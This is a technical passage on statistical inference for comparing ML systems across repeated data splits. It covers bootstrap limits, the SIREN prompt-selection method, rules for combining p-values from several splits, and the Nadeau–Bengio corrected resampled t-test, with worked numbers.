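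Bootstrapping cannot remove a bias that is present in every resample. Fiedler examines what happens when a judge's error rates are measured on one model's answers and reused for another model. On biology questions, the sum q₀ + q₁ − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, so the rates were not interchangeable. Using the same rates for both models led to a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

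The item bootstrap can also fail in small pools. André and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on 24 medical imaging tasks of two types, with 19 trained models for each type. Reliable intervals required anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and how it was averaged. Metrics that give every class equal weight required more cases than those that pool all classes.

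They also warn that an interval can shrink to a single point. If systems A and B get the same result on all 30 items of a small pool, every resample gives a lead of zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though the systems could plausibly disagree on nearly 10% of new items.

### Choosing among prompts with SIREN

Prompt searches are often too expensive to repeat in every resample. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), which starts after the search has finished. The search leaves a *frozen shortlist* of candidate prompts, and SIREN evaluates them on a separate pool of items that the search never used. In the experiments, the search used 100 questions and the evaluation more than 1,100, with six or ten prompts on the shortlist. The procedure for one system is:

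1. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Calculate each prompt's average score on the scoring half.
3. Turn these averages into weights that add up to 1, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Score every prompt on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat for all splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

The outcome is the expected score of a rule that picks one prompt at random according to the weights.

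An item can affect this outcome in two ways. When it is in the held-out half, it raises or lowers the scores themselves. When it is in the scoring half, it shifts weight from one prompt to another. SIREN adds up both effects in a single *item contribution*:

contribution of item i = average over splits of (evaluation term + selection term).

The evaluation term subtracts each prompt's average score from the item's score under that prompt, then weights the differences by the prompts' weights. The selection term takes the change the item causes in each prompt's weight, multiplies it by that prompt's held-out score, and adds up the products. Both terms also include a factor that allows for the item being in only half of the pool. If only the better of two prompts gets an item right, the item shifts weight towards that prompt whenever the item is in the scoring half, so its selection term is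 positive.

SIREN computes the interval using random multipliers. For each item, it draws a number from the standard normal distribution and multiplies it by the difference between the item's contribution and the average contribution. The sum of these products, divided by the number of items, is one simulated error of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues simulate 2,000 errors and use their percentiles to set the interval. In each simulation, an item has the same multiplier for all splits, systems and search budgets, much as the shared-sign test uses one coin toss per item. This preserves the dependence between results that share items, so the same multipliers also give intervals for the difference between two systems.

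Adding up contributions works only if a small change in the scores causes a small change in the weights, which is called the *smooth-selection* condition. Choosing the prompt with the highest score violates this condition because one item can change the winner when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations with prompts of varying similarity, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval fell to 89.8% with this rule. It stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with *softmax*, a smooth rule that makes each weight proportional to exp(score/τ).

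The method is fast because the bootstrap only multiplies and adds stored numbers. The searches in the experiments had budgets of 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, so repeating one 2,000 times would take between 1 and 13 billion tokens for a single model and subject. Because the bootstrap does not repeat the search, its interval leaves out the variation between searches.

The smooth rule also changes what SIREN estimates. The main experiments set τ to 1, which favors higher scores only slightly when scores lie between 0 and 1. If one of ten prompts scores 0.40 and the other nine score 0.30, the best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9%, so the result is almost the average of the shortlist. Few teams would deploy prompts that way. With a τ of 0.01, the best prompt would get over 99.9% of the weight, but the rule would be nearly as abrupt as choosing the winner.

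The comparisons with other methods need the same caution. On mathematics questions with prompts from a random search, the winning prompt scored on average 3.06 points above the reference value, and SIREN's estimate was 0.01 points below it. But the reference value was the expected score of the softmax rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.06 points may reflect the difference between that rule and picking the winner, as well as the optimism of reporting a winner's score. A team that plans to deploy the winner should check that its confidence interval applies to that decision.

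### A normal interval for refitted systems

If each split trains new models, the evaluator may be able to avoid the bootstrap altogether. The central limit theorem in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* implies that the average over splits is approximately normal in large pools, and that its variance is the full-pool variance multiplied by

(1/π + M − 1)/M,

where π is the evaluation set's share of the pool and M is the paper's symbol for the number of splits, R. The factor is 2 for a single half-split and 1.05 for 20. If each split evaluates a fifth of the pool, it is 5 for one split and 1.2 for 20. For k-fold cross-validation, it is 1 with any number of repetitions.

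This is the variance formula for fixed systems in another form. The 95% interval is then

average lead ± 1.96 × √(factor × S²/N),

which gives about −0.01 to 0.11 in the running example, the same as the item bootstrap. The theorem assumes that the evaluation share stays fixed as the pool grows, so it does not apply to leave-one-out cross-validation, which evaluates one item at a time.

The interval is for the average performance of the models trained on these particular splits. A company could achieve exactly this average by keeping all the models and choosing one at random for each new item. If the models predict a number, averaging their predictions would give a squared error at least as low. But most companies would retrain one model on the whole pool, and the interval does not strictly apply to that model.

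The paper's main example helps show why this interval can be too narrow when two models perform alike. To predict whether households in Ghana will be below the poverty line 13 years later, the paper compares a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a baseline that predicts the average poverty rate for everyone. Suppose the forest finds almost no pattern in the data and its predictions approach that average. The two models then make nearly the same error on every household, so the standard error shrinks towards zero, even though each training set still has a random effect.

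The proposed repair first tests whether any of the fitted models beats the baseline:

1. In each split, calculate the forest's error on the evaluation set minus the baseline's error on the whole pool. Because the two errors come from different sets of households, the sampling noise does not cancel out.
2. Estimate how much these differences vary and how strongly they vary together because the splits share items.
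3. Divide each difference by its standard error, keep only those that favour the forest, and add up their squares.
4. Simulate the same sum many times from a normal distribution with the estimated correlations but no advantage for the forest. The 95th percentile is the critical value.

If the observed sum exceeds the critical value, the evaluator reports the normal interval. Otherwise, the evaluator extends that interval to include zero. For example, if the normal interval for the reduction in error is 0.004 to 0.010 but the test result is not significant, the evaluator reports 0 to 0.010.

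In large samples, this protects against finding an improvement when the forest is no better than the baseline. It can still exaggerate the improvement if the forest is only slightly better, because the test may be significant while the standard error is too small. For evaluators who care about the improvement's size, the paper offers a stricter version that uses the normal interval only if the forest beats the baseline by more than a margin fixed in advance. An extension covers comparisons between two trained models.

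The test gains power by estimating how strongly the splits are correlated. Methods that take the median of the p-values or intervals from separate splits have to allow for the worst possible dependence between splits, so they are conservative for most data.

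## Reporting the median, the best or the worst split

A permutation test within each of the 20 half-splits in the running example gives 20 valid p-values, and they can differ widely although the systems and the items are the same. A typical set, sorted from smallest to largest, might be:

0.019, 0.041, 0.096, 0.12, 0.17, 0.19, 0.24, 0.26, 0.33, 0.36, 0.36, 0.38, 0.48, 0.50, 0.63, 0.65, 0.81, 0.82, 1, 1

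In the best split for A, A wins 15 items and B wins 4. In each of the two middle splits, A wins 12 and B wins 7. Of the last two splits, one is a tie and B leads by one item in the other.

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann, in *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008), call the use of a single split a "p-value lottery". Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Inference* (2015), illustrate this with 50 random splits of one dataset and describe the resulting p-values for the same variable as "wildly different".

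An evaluator can summarize 20 p-values in several ways. The smallest supports the claim that at least one split showed a difference, and the largest supports the claim that all of them did. The median describes a typical split, and the mean gives every split some influence. Many papers instead report the share of splits with a p-value below 0.05, which is 2 out of 20 here. All of these are reasonable descriptions of the splits, but none is automatically a p-value for the comparison as a whole.

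| Summary | Value in the example | False positives if uncorrected | Multiply by | Corrected value | False positives after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.019 | 42% | 20 | 0.38 | 3.6% |
| Median | 0.36 | 0.9% | 2 | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.85 | under 0.1% |
| Largest | 1 | 0.003% | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |

The false positive rates are for 20 half-splits of two fixed systems that are equally good, at the 5% level. With a normal approximation, A's lead in a split, divided by its standard error, is

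z = √0.5 × G + √0.5 × E,

where G and E are independent standard normal variables. G is the luck of the pool, which all 20 splits share, and E is the luck of the division, which is new in every split. A split is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In a pool that favors neither system (G = 0), a split has a 0.6% chance of being significant, and at least one of the 20 is significant 11% of the time. These figures rise to 4% and 54% if G is 1, and to 22% and 99% if G is 2. Averaged over all pools, the chance of at least one significant split is 42%. This is lower than the 64% that 20 independent tests would give, because the splits overlap, but an evaluator who reports the best split still has a false positive rate eight times the nominal one.

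The share of significant splits is also easy to misread. It averages 5% when the systems are equally good, but significant results tend to occur together because the splits draw on the same pool of items. Four or more of 20 half-splits are significant about 8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for 20 independent tests.

### A correction that works under any dependence

All but one of the corrections in the table come from a rule that Rüger published in 1978. If p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest of R valid p-values, then

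(R/k) × p₍ₖ₎

is also a valid p-value (capped at 1), however the p-values depend on each other. The evaluator must choose k in advance. With k = 1, this is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by R. With k = R/2, it doubles the median, and with k = R, it leaves the largest p-value as it is.

If the systems are equally good, the doubled median of the p-values from 20 splits is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. A doubled median that small requires at least ten p-values of at most 0.025. Each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of being that small, so the expected number of them is at most 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. By *Markov's inequality*, a count that is never negative and averages at most 0.5 can reach 10 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.5. The splits don't have to be independent, because expected values add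 up even when splits share items.

For general k, the corrected value is at most α only if at least k p-values are at most αk/R. The expected number of such p-values is at most αk, so by Markov's inequality the probability that there are at least k of them is at most α.

Under the same rule, if an evaluator declares a difference whenever at least half the splits have p-values below 0.05, the false positive rate is guaranteed to be at most 10%. To guarantee at most 5% with the same p-value threshold, the evaluator would have to require every split to be significant.

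Doubling the mean p-value is valid, by a slightly different argument. Suppose each split gets a score of 2 − 2p/0.05, or zero if this is negative. When the systems are equally good, the expected score is at most 0.05. If the mean p-value is at most 0.025, the average score is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens at most 5% of the time when the systems are equally good. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) credits this result to Rüschendorf and notes that no factor below 2 works in general.

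*Combining individually valid and conditionally i.i.d. P-variables* (Mattner, 2010) describes a case in which the correction mattered. A study used 612 sightings to test whether seven primate species in Cameroon associate with each other. Two sightings on the same day might have been of the same animals, so the researchers picked one sighting per day at random and ran the test on those. They did this 1,000 times. A quarter of the p-values were 0.01 or less, a quarter were 0.09 or more, and the largest was 0.7. The median was 0.03, which looks significant, but the researchers reported twice that, 0.06.

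They multiplied the median by 1.846 instead of 2 because random selections repeated on the same data are not dependent in the worst possible way. Once the data are fixed, each selection is an independent draw. Mattner proves that the smallest valid factor is then the largest value of

P(at least k successes in R trials)/q,

where q is the success probability in each trial and can be anything from 0 to 1. For the tenth smallest of 20 p-values, the factor is 1.46. In the running example, this gives 0.53 instead of 0.72. The factor approaches 2 as the number of splits grows.

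Mattner also discusses a genetics study that repeated its analysis on ten random subsamples and reported "consistent results". One could interpret this as reporting the largest p-value, which needs no correction, but only if the researchers decided to report the largest before seeing the ten results.

### Why the median can be too lenient in theory and too strict in practice

Under the worst possible dependence, the uncorrected median has twice its nominal false positive rate. This happens if, for example, exactly half of the 20 splits have p-values below 0.05 in 10% of pools, and none do in the other pools. Any given split then has a p-value below 0.05 in 10% × 1/2 = 5% of cases, as it should, but the tenth smallest p-value (the lower median) is below 0.05 in 10% of pools.

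When fixed systems are compared on random halves of a 200-item pool, the median split has about the same lead as the full pool. But its p-value is based on the standard error for 100 items, which is √2 times the standard error for 200. So the median p-value is below 0.05 only if the pool's lead is at least about 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 times its own standard error, which happens by chance 0.6% of the time. With only 20 splits, the tenth smallest p-value still varies somewhat, which raises the rate to 0.9%.

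With many splits whose correlation is ρ, the median is significant only if the difference is at least about 1.96/√ρ standard errors. This threshold is 4.4 standard errors when each split evaluates a fifth of the items, so the median almost never produces a false positive. It falls to 2.2 when each split evaluates four fifths, which gives a false positive rate of about 3%. Refitting the systems often lowers the correlation, which makes the median stricter and the smallest p-value even less trustworthy.

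Calibration can also move the dependence towards the worst case. Suppose calibration selects each of two prompts in about half of the splits. If the pool happens to suit the first prompt, the p-values may be small only in the splits where that prompt was selected. The median could then depend on which prompt was selected in slightly more than half of the splits. An evaluator can check for this by plotting the p-values separately for each selected prompt.

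### How much power the corrections cost

Valid corrections can be compared by how often they detect a real difference. Take one that is large enough for a single half-split to detect 50% of the time. Under the same normal approximation as before, with 20 half-splits of fixed systems:

| Method | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|
| One split, chosen in advance | 50% |
| 20 × smallest p-value | 62% |
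| 2 × median p-value | 37% |
| 2 × mean p-value | about 15% |
| Largest p-value | 5% |
| Average lead, one sign per item | 77% |

Doubling the median p-value is less likely to detect the difference than running one split. Guo and Shah (2024), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, also report that rules designed for the worst case can have less power than a single split. Using the median makes the result more reproducible, but averaging the leads also does this, without the loss of power. When a single split has a 50% chance of detecting the difference, two random half-splits of the same pool disagree about significance a third of the time, while two evaluators who each test the average of 20 splits disagree only about 7% of the time.

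The Bonferroni correction does surprisingly well despite its reputation for being strict. It is strict when the tests are nearly identical, but half-splits differ enough that the smallest of 20 p-values is often very small if the difference is real. In simulations in *MATCH* (2026), which tests hypotheses about complex data such as shapes and networks, the Bonferroni-corrected minimum p-value had the second-highest power of several rules for combining repeated splits.

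The *Cauchy combination*, which came first, converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p) × π), averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. Its guarantee is approximate and most accurate for very small p-values. The method also suits small evaluation sets with right-or-wrong scores poorly, because a tied split has a p-value of exactly 1, which the formula turns into minus infinity. In the running example, the two splits with a p-value of 1 would make the combined p-value 1, regardless of the other 18.

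### The median p-value and the p-value of the median score

An evaluator who reports a median may mean the median p-value or the median score. The median p-value summarises 20 tests, each on 100 items. The median score is the middle value of A's 20 leads, which is 0.05 in the example. Its p-value is the probability that equally good systems would have a median lead at least this large, and it comes from a single test that uses all the items.

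The evaluator can find that probability with the shared-sign permutation test, in which one coin toss per item applies to every split. In each repetition, the computer takes the median of the 20 split leads instead of their average. The test also works with any other summary, including the best or the worst split, as long as the evaluator chooses it before looking at the results. Because a median is not a sum of separate item contributions, the computer must recalculate the split leads in each repetition, but this takes very little time when the scores are stored.

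In the example, the median lead of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.14, compared with about 0.11 for the average lead. For the best split, the summary is the largest lead that either system has in any split. Equally good systems produce a largest lead of at least 0.11 in about 17% of pools, so the best split's p-value rises from 0.019 to about 0.17. This is less than half the Bonferroni value of 0.38, because the permutation uses the actual overlap between the splits instead of allowing for any possible dependence between them.

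The worst split can be tested in the same way. B leads by one item in A's worst split, but this is weak evidence against A. When two systems are equally good, the higher-scoring one usually has a worst split less favourable than that, and the p-value is about 0.2. The permutation also shows that if A and B are equally good, one of them leads in all 20 half-splits by chance in roughly 10% of pools.

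The median p-value can itself serve as the summary if the 20 within-split p-values are recomputed after every set of coin tosses. When the systems are equally good, a median of 0.36 or lower occurs in only about one pool in seven, so the p-value is about 0.14. Doubling the median gives 0.72 on the same data. The first p-value is lower only because the recomputation takes into account how the splits depend on each other.

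For fixed systems, this test is exact with any summary. If the systems are calibrated separately for each split, the test has the same limitations as the shared-sign test of the average. Extreme summaries, such as the best or worst split, are also riskier in that case because a single unusual calibration can determine them.

### Choosing the quantile after seeing the data

Rüger's rule does not specify which k to use. Mattner suggests the median on intuitive grounds but admits that this choice is mathematically arbitrary. Trying several values of k and reporting the best result invalidates the rule's guarantee.

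*P-values for high-dimensional regression* describes a way to search over quantiles and still control false positives. The method aims to find which of a very large number of variables affect an outcome. In each split, it uses one half of the data to select promising variables and the other half to test them. For each variable, it divides every quantile of the p-values across splits by the corresponding fraction, so the median is doubled and the lowest 10% point is multiplied by ten. It then takes the smallest result and multiplies it by 1 − log(γ), where γ is the lowest fraction searched. With the recommended γ of 0.05, this factor is about 4.

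In simulations, the method had more power than a single split and selected far fewer irrelevant variables. A single split can miss a variable if the first half doesn't select it, so repeating the split helps more in variable selection than in a comparison of two fixed systems. In the running example, the best result is 20 × 0.019 = 0.38, and multiplying it by the factor of 4 gives 1.52, which is capped at 1.

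Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, apply similar rules to neural networks, for example to test whether a region of an image helps a network make predictions. Training takes a lot of computation, so they usually use only 3 to 10 splits. One of their two options is Rüger's rule with a fixed k. The other, from Hommel, tries every k and multiplies the smallest resulting p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/R, which is 2.3 for 5 splits and 3.6 for 20.

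Searching makes sense if the evaluator doesn't know whether a real effect would appear in a few splits or in most of them. Two fixed systems have the same true difference in every split, so there is little reason to search.

### Using the order of the splits

Random splits made in the same way are *exchangeable*, which means that their p-values are equally likely to appear in any order. Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining exchangeable p-values*, use this to improve on nearly all the standard rules. They prove that exchangeability cannot improve any rule that ignores the order of the p-values, so their improved rules use the order in which the splits produced them. (Mattner's lower factor relies on a stronger condition than exchangeability, namely that the splits are independent once the data are fixed.)

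For the mean, the new rule computes the average of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on, and doubles the smallest of these averages. For the median, the difference is significant at the 5% level if, at any point in the sequence, at least half of the p-values so far are 0.025 or lower. The ordinary doubled median applies this criterion only to the full sequence. Checking at every point requires no further correction because of an extension of Markov's inequality. For exchangeable quantities that are never negative, the limit on the chance that the average is large also applies to the chance that the running average is ever large.

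For 20 half-splits of fixed systems, the chance of detecting the difference in the power comparison rises from 37% to at least 55%, while the false positive rate rises from 0.3% to just under 5%. The evaluator also does not have to fix the number of splits in advance, because the guarantee holds no matter when they stop adding splits.

But most of this power comes from the first two splits. If either has a p-value of 0.025 or lower, the combined result is significant whatever the later p-values are. In the running example, the combined p-value is 0.038 if the luckiest split is one of the first two, which has a one in ten chance. In the least favourable order, it is 0.72. The rule is valid only if the evaluator keeps the original order. A second evaluator with new splits could easily reach a different conclusion, so the result again depends partly on the luck of the split, which repeated splitting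 is meant to prevent.

This approach does not improve the Bonferroni correction, as *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) notes, because the smallest p-value at any point in the sequence is the smallest overall.

Gasparin and colleagues also improve rules by using a random number. For instance, an evaluator can multiply the mean p-value by 2/(2 − U) instead of 2, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This factor is between 1 and 2, so the result is never larger than with doubling. But few readers will accept a finding that became significant because of a random number drawn after the analysis.

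### Estimating the dependence

The worst-case rules are strict because they ignore the actual dependence between splits. An early method for comparing prediction errors, described by van de Wiel, Berkhof and van Wieringen (2009) in *Testing the prediction error difference between two predictors*, also combines p-values across splits. It applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the paired errors of two prediction methods within each split, then either takes the median of the p-values or converts each one to a z-score and averages the z-scores. If the p-values are one-sided, the z-scores can preserve the direction of each split's result, so splits that favour one method cancel splits that favour the other.

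The significance threshold for an average z-score depends on how the individual z-scores are related. If the 20 z-scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their average has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/20. For half-splits of fixed systems this is 0.525, so an average of 1.42 is enough for significance at the 5% level. Using the usual threshold of 1.96 reduces the false positive rate to about 0.7%. But Guo and Shah prove that under other kinds of dependence, a threshold meant for a single z-score can produce twice the nominal number of false positives. Doubling the threshold guarantees validity but greatly reduces power.

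ρ can be estimated from the z-scores. Unlike raw split scores, they have a known variance of 1, so their variance across splits should be about 1 − ρ. In the running example, the split leads have a standard deviation of 0.031, and the standard error within a split is 0.043. The squared ratio is about 0.5, so the estimate of ρ is also about 0.5, the correct value for half-splits.

This works for fixed systems, but the z-scores may not be jointly normal if part of each split is used to make a choice. Guo and Shah discuss a test of whether several averages are all zero. It uses one part of the data to find the direction in which the averages seem to differ from zero, and the other part to test for a difference in that direction. Each split's z-score is approximately normal, but the average of the z-scores over 200 splits is clearly not, even in large samples. Guo and Shah list the method in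 *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (Liu, Yu and Li, 2022) among those that rely on joint normality, so their criticism applies to it too. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, that method's false positive rate was close to 5%, while traditional rules for combining p-values produced almost no false positives and had less power.

Guo and Shah's solution is to learn the dependence from the data:

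1. Draw many random subsets of the items, each smaller than the full pool.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on every subset, with the same number of splits, and record the test statistic from each split.
3. Rank all these statistics together. Replace each one with the value at the same rank in the distribution it should have when there is no difference, such as the standard normal distribution for z-scores.
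4. Summarise the new values within each subset, for example by averaging them.
5. Compare the original summary with these summaries to obtain the p-value.

Step 3 is the *rank transform*. Without it, a real difference between the systems would also appear in the subsets, making the original result look ordinary. The transform removes the overall shift but keeps the tendency of splits from the same subset to be high or low together. A variant of the method compares several summaries, uses the best one, and corrects for that choice.

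The false positive rate approaches the nominal level as the pool grows, but there is no guarantee for a small pool. The method can be slow, since 1,000 subsets with 20 splits each require 20,000 calibrations per system. Gasparin and colleagues acknowledge that the method should have more power than their rules when its assumptions hold. Their rules need only the p-values and are valid for any number of items, as long as each p-value is valid.

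### Confidence intervals from medians

In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) use medians for confidence intervals as well as p-values. They study whether a treatment, such as access to small loans, helps some people more than others. In each split, they train a model on one half of the data to predict who is likely to benefit, then use the other half to measure how much those people actually benefit. They report the median estimate across splits, along with the medians of the lower and upper confidence limits.

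The intervals must be wider than usual for the same reason that the median p-value must be doubled. If the true value is the same in every split, the median lower limit can be too high only if at least half the lower limits are too high. This can be up to twice as likely as a single lower limit being too high, and the same is true of the upper limit. Taking the median limits of 95% intervals therefore guarantees only 90% coverage, and guaranteeing 95% requires 97.5% intervals within the splits.

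In the running example, a typical half-split has a lead of 0.05 and a 97.5% interval from about −0.05 to 0.15. The item bootstrap on the full pool gives an interval of −0.01 to 0.11. The median interval is about 60% wider, mainly because each split uses only half of the items.

When a new model is trained for each split, the true value also changes from split to split, so it is less clear what the median interval should contain. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* points out that covering the median true value also requires that the true values not vary too much between splits. This may need a training set that is large compared with the evaluation set.

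Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that researchers who use one split may unintentionally look for a "good" one that supports what they already believe. Fixing the random seed in advance would prevent this, but they note that the resulting split might still be unusual. Taking medians addresses both problems.

### When a worst-case rule is worth its cost

Fava, in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, argues that worst-case rules are usually too strict. In applications to poverty prediction and charitable giving, a test that averages the scores over splits and relies on the central limit theorem had more power than the existing alternatives. The gain was often large enough to turn a non-significant result into a significant one.

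The objection is convincing for fixed systems, where the dependence comes only from shared items and the evaluator can reproduce it exactly by flipping signs. An evaluator who has the item results for A and B should do that instead of doubling the median of 0.36.

The doubled median is useful when the dependence between splits is unknown, because it needs only a valid test within each split. The paired permutation test provides one for any calibration method. Fava's theorem, by contrast, requires a large pool and models that stabilize as the data grow. A prompt search that returns very different prompts from similar calibration sets may not meet these conditions with 200 items. Readers can also compute the doubled median from a paper that lists the p-value of every split but not the results for individual items.

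The combined test also has a slightly different null hypothesis. With calibration, each split compares its own versions of A and B, and the null hypothesis is that the two systems are exchangeable in every split. A small combined p-value is evidence that they are not exchangeable for at least some calibrations. It does not show that A is better on average, so the evaluator should also report the average lead.

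## What to do when only split scores are available

Many papers publish only split scores, or their mean and standard deviation. Without item results, readers can't swap the systems' results on individual items or resample the items. The t-test across splits counts shared items as new evidence, but readers can still correct for this if they know the sizes of the calibration and evaluation sets.

### The corrected resampled t-test

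Nadeau and Bengio's correction changes one term of the ordinary t-test. If s is the standard deviation of the R split differences, the ordinary test estimates the variance of their mean as s² × 1/R. The *corrected resampled t-test* uses

s² × (1/R + evaluation size/calibration size)

and compares the resulting t with the usual critical value for R − 1 degrees of freedom.

The extra term comes from ρ, the correlation between scores from different splits. The ordinary estimate of the mean score's variance is too small by a factor of 1 + Rρ/(1 − ρ), so the correction replaces 1/R with 1/R + ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ equals the evaluation set's share of the pool, the extra term ρ/(1 − ρ) is the evaluation size divided by the calibration size.

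In the running example, s is 0.0307 and both sets contain 100 items, so the term in brackets is 1/20 + 1 = 1.05. The standard error rises from 0.0069 to 0.0315, and t falls from 7.3 to 1.59. With 19 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.13. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, slightly wider than the interval from resampling the items.

A published t can be corrected without the scores by dividing it by √(1 + R × evaluation size/calibration size).

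| Design | Scores | Divide the published t by | Published t needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 splits, half the items evaluated | 20 | 4.58 | 9.6 |
| 20 splits, a fifth evaluated | 20 | 2.45 | 5.1 |
| 30 splits, 30% evaluated | 30 | 3.72 | 7.6 |
| Tenfold cross-validation, once | 10 | 1.45 | 3.3 |
| Tenfold cross-validation, ten times | 100 | 3.48 | 6.9 |

A reader with an exact p-value can convert it back to a t statistic before applying the correction. For 20 splits, a published p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a t of 3.88. The corrected p-value is 0.13 if each split used a fifth of the items for evaluation, and 0.41 if it used half.

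### Working from a published mean and "±"

The correction needs the standard deviation of the paired differences, but papers usually report only each system's own standard deviation. Suppose A and B are both right on 126 of the 162 tied items in the running example. A's accuracy is then 75.0 ± 3.1% across half-splits, and B's is 70.0 ± 3.2%. From these figures alone, the standard deviation of the paired differences could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points, and the corrected t could be anywhere from 0.8 to more than 20.

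Treating the two columns as independent gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points and a corrected t of 1.1, compared with the actual 1.59. This assumption is usually cautious because an evaluation set with many hard items lowers both scores, so the paired differences vary less than they would if the scores were independent. A significant result is therefore fairly safe, but readers can conclude little from a non-significant one. If the paper lists both systems' scores for every split, subtracting them row by row makes the assumption unnecessary.

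The "±" may also be a standard error. For a fixed system with accuracy p, the standard deviation across splits should be close to

√(p(1 − p)/N × calibration size/evaluation size),

which is 3.1 points for A. A paper that printed 75.0 ± 0.7% would almost certainly be giving the standard error of 20 splits, and multiplying by √20 recovers the standard deviation. Someone who put the standard error into the corrected test by mistake would get a t of 7.1 and miss the problem entirely.

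For two fixed systems with right-or-wrong scores, the split differences are enough to estimate roughly how many items the systems disagreed on. The variance of the paired difference on one item is s² × evaluation size × N/calibration size, or 0.1885 in the example. Adding the squared lead, 0.0025, gives a disagreement rate of 0.191, or 38 items out of 200. Since A leads by ten items, it must have won 24 of these and lost 14.

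The estimate is rough because a standard deviation from 20 splits is uncertain, and the number of disagreements could easily be anywhere from 26 to 50. But A's lead is not significant at either end of that range. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.08 for 18 wins against 8, and p = 0.20 for 30 against 20.

### What the correction assumes

The correction is well founded for fixed systems because the standard deviation across splits equals the full-pool standard error times √(calibration size/evaluation size), and the extra term reverses this scaling. With many splits, the corrected standard error therefore approaches the one calculated from item results.

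When each split refits the systems, the correction still assumes that the scores are correlated only because the splits share evaluation items. The test produces too many false positives if the true correlation is higher than assumed, and misses real differences if it is lower.

The split scores cannot show which is the case, because they do not determine ρ. The running example's mean and standard deviation give these results under different assumptions:

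| Assumed correlation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The lead is significant at the 5% level if the correlation is below 0.36. In general, the break-even point is where

ρ/(1 − ρ) = ((t/c)² − 1)/R,

with t the uncorrected value and c the critical value. For fixed systems on half-splits, ρ is 0.5, so A's lead is not significant. For retrained models, Nadeau and Bengio measured correlations on both sides of 0.36, so the same table of scores would settle nothing. Reporting the break-even correlation is more honest than reporting a single corrected p-value, because it shows how much depends on the assumption.

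More detailed data do not fully solve the problem for learning algorithms. As Zeng and colleagues explain, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no variance estimate computed from the errors on individual items in one run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. The same argument covers repeated k-fold cross-validation, because one dataset gives only one sample of the random variation that all its splits share. The theorem still allows useful biased estimates, and unbiased ones in special cases. Comparing two fixed systems is one such case, because their results on different items are independent.

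Zeng and colleagues tested the correction in the 420 scenarios where they had measured the uncorrected test's errors. The corrected test's false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten folds. In a second set of simulations with a different design, the corrected test kept to its nominal rate. The correction is much better than no correction, but a corrected p-value of 0.04 for retrained models is weak evidence.

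### Real differences that the test misses

Eve and colleagues examined how often the corrected test detects differences between real models. They compared three image networks, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101_2, on the medical task of classifying microscope images of tissue. The study sets contained between 30 and 800 images, and each split held out a fifth of them. For each size, the team ran the comparison with 50 random seeds and up to 20 splits per run.

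A separate set of 244,912 images showed which network was better on average. By this standard, 14 of the 15 combinations of network pair and study size had a significant difference. With 20 splits, the corrected test missed nine of these 14 differences in all 50 runs. Its highest detection rate with 20 splits was 32%, for DenseNet121 against WideResNet101_2 with 800 images.

The average scores were much more informative than the test. With 100 images, DenseNet121 was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than WideResNet101_2. Its average score over 20 splits was higher in all 50 runs, but the difference was significant in only three. Someone who has to pick one network should pick the one with the higher average, even if the difference isn't significant.

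More splits do not help much, because the test's standard error stops shrinking. As R grows, 1/R vanishes but the ratio of evaluation to calibration items remains, so t approaches

average difference/(s × √(evaluation size/calibration size)).

If each split evaluates a fifth of the items, the average difference must be about 1.15 times the standard deviation across splits to be significant with 20 splits, and 0.98 times with an unlimited number. If each split evaluates half of them, these thresholds rise to 2.14 and 1.96. In the experiment, some detection rates rose with the number of splits, but only up to about five or ten splits, after which they fluctuated.

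Part of this limit is real, since a small study set cannot support a confident conclusion about new images. But the correction may also overstate it. With 20 splits, the largest gain that Eve and colleagues measured was equivalent to making the test set eleven times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.04, while the correction assumes 0.2. If the differences between two networks were correlated this weakly, the corrected standard error would be about 1.8 times too large.

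Eve and colleagues also checked for false positives by comparing each network with itself, using one group of splits against another from the same run. The test rejected in under 3% of these comparisons on average, and they conclude that it is calibrated but conservative.

A low rejection rate in this check does not show how the corrected test behaves when two different networks are equally good. The simulations by Zeng and colleagues are better evidence on that point. In this check, both groups of splits draw on the same images, so an unusually easy study set raises both averages equally. Subtracting one average from the other removes the shared variation that the correction is meant to account for. The differences are then uncorrelated, and even the ordinary t-test should reject only about 5% of the time. The corrected test should reject even less often, about 4% of the time with two splits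 per group and 0.2% with ten, so a low rate was to be expected.

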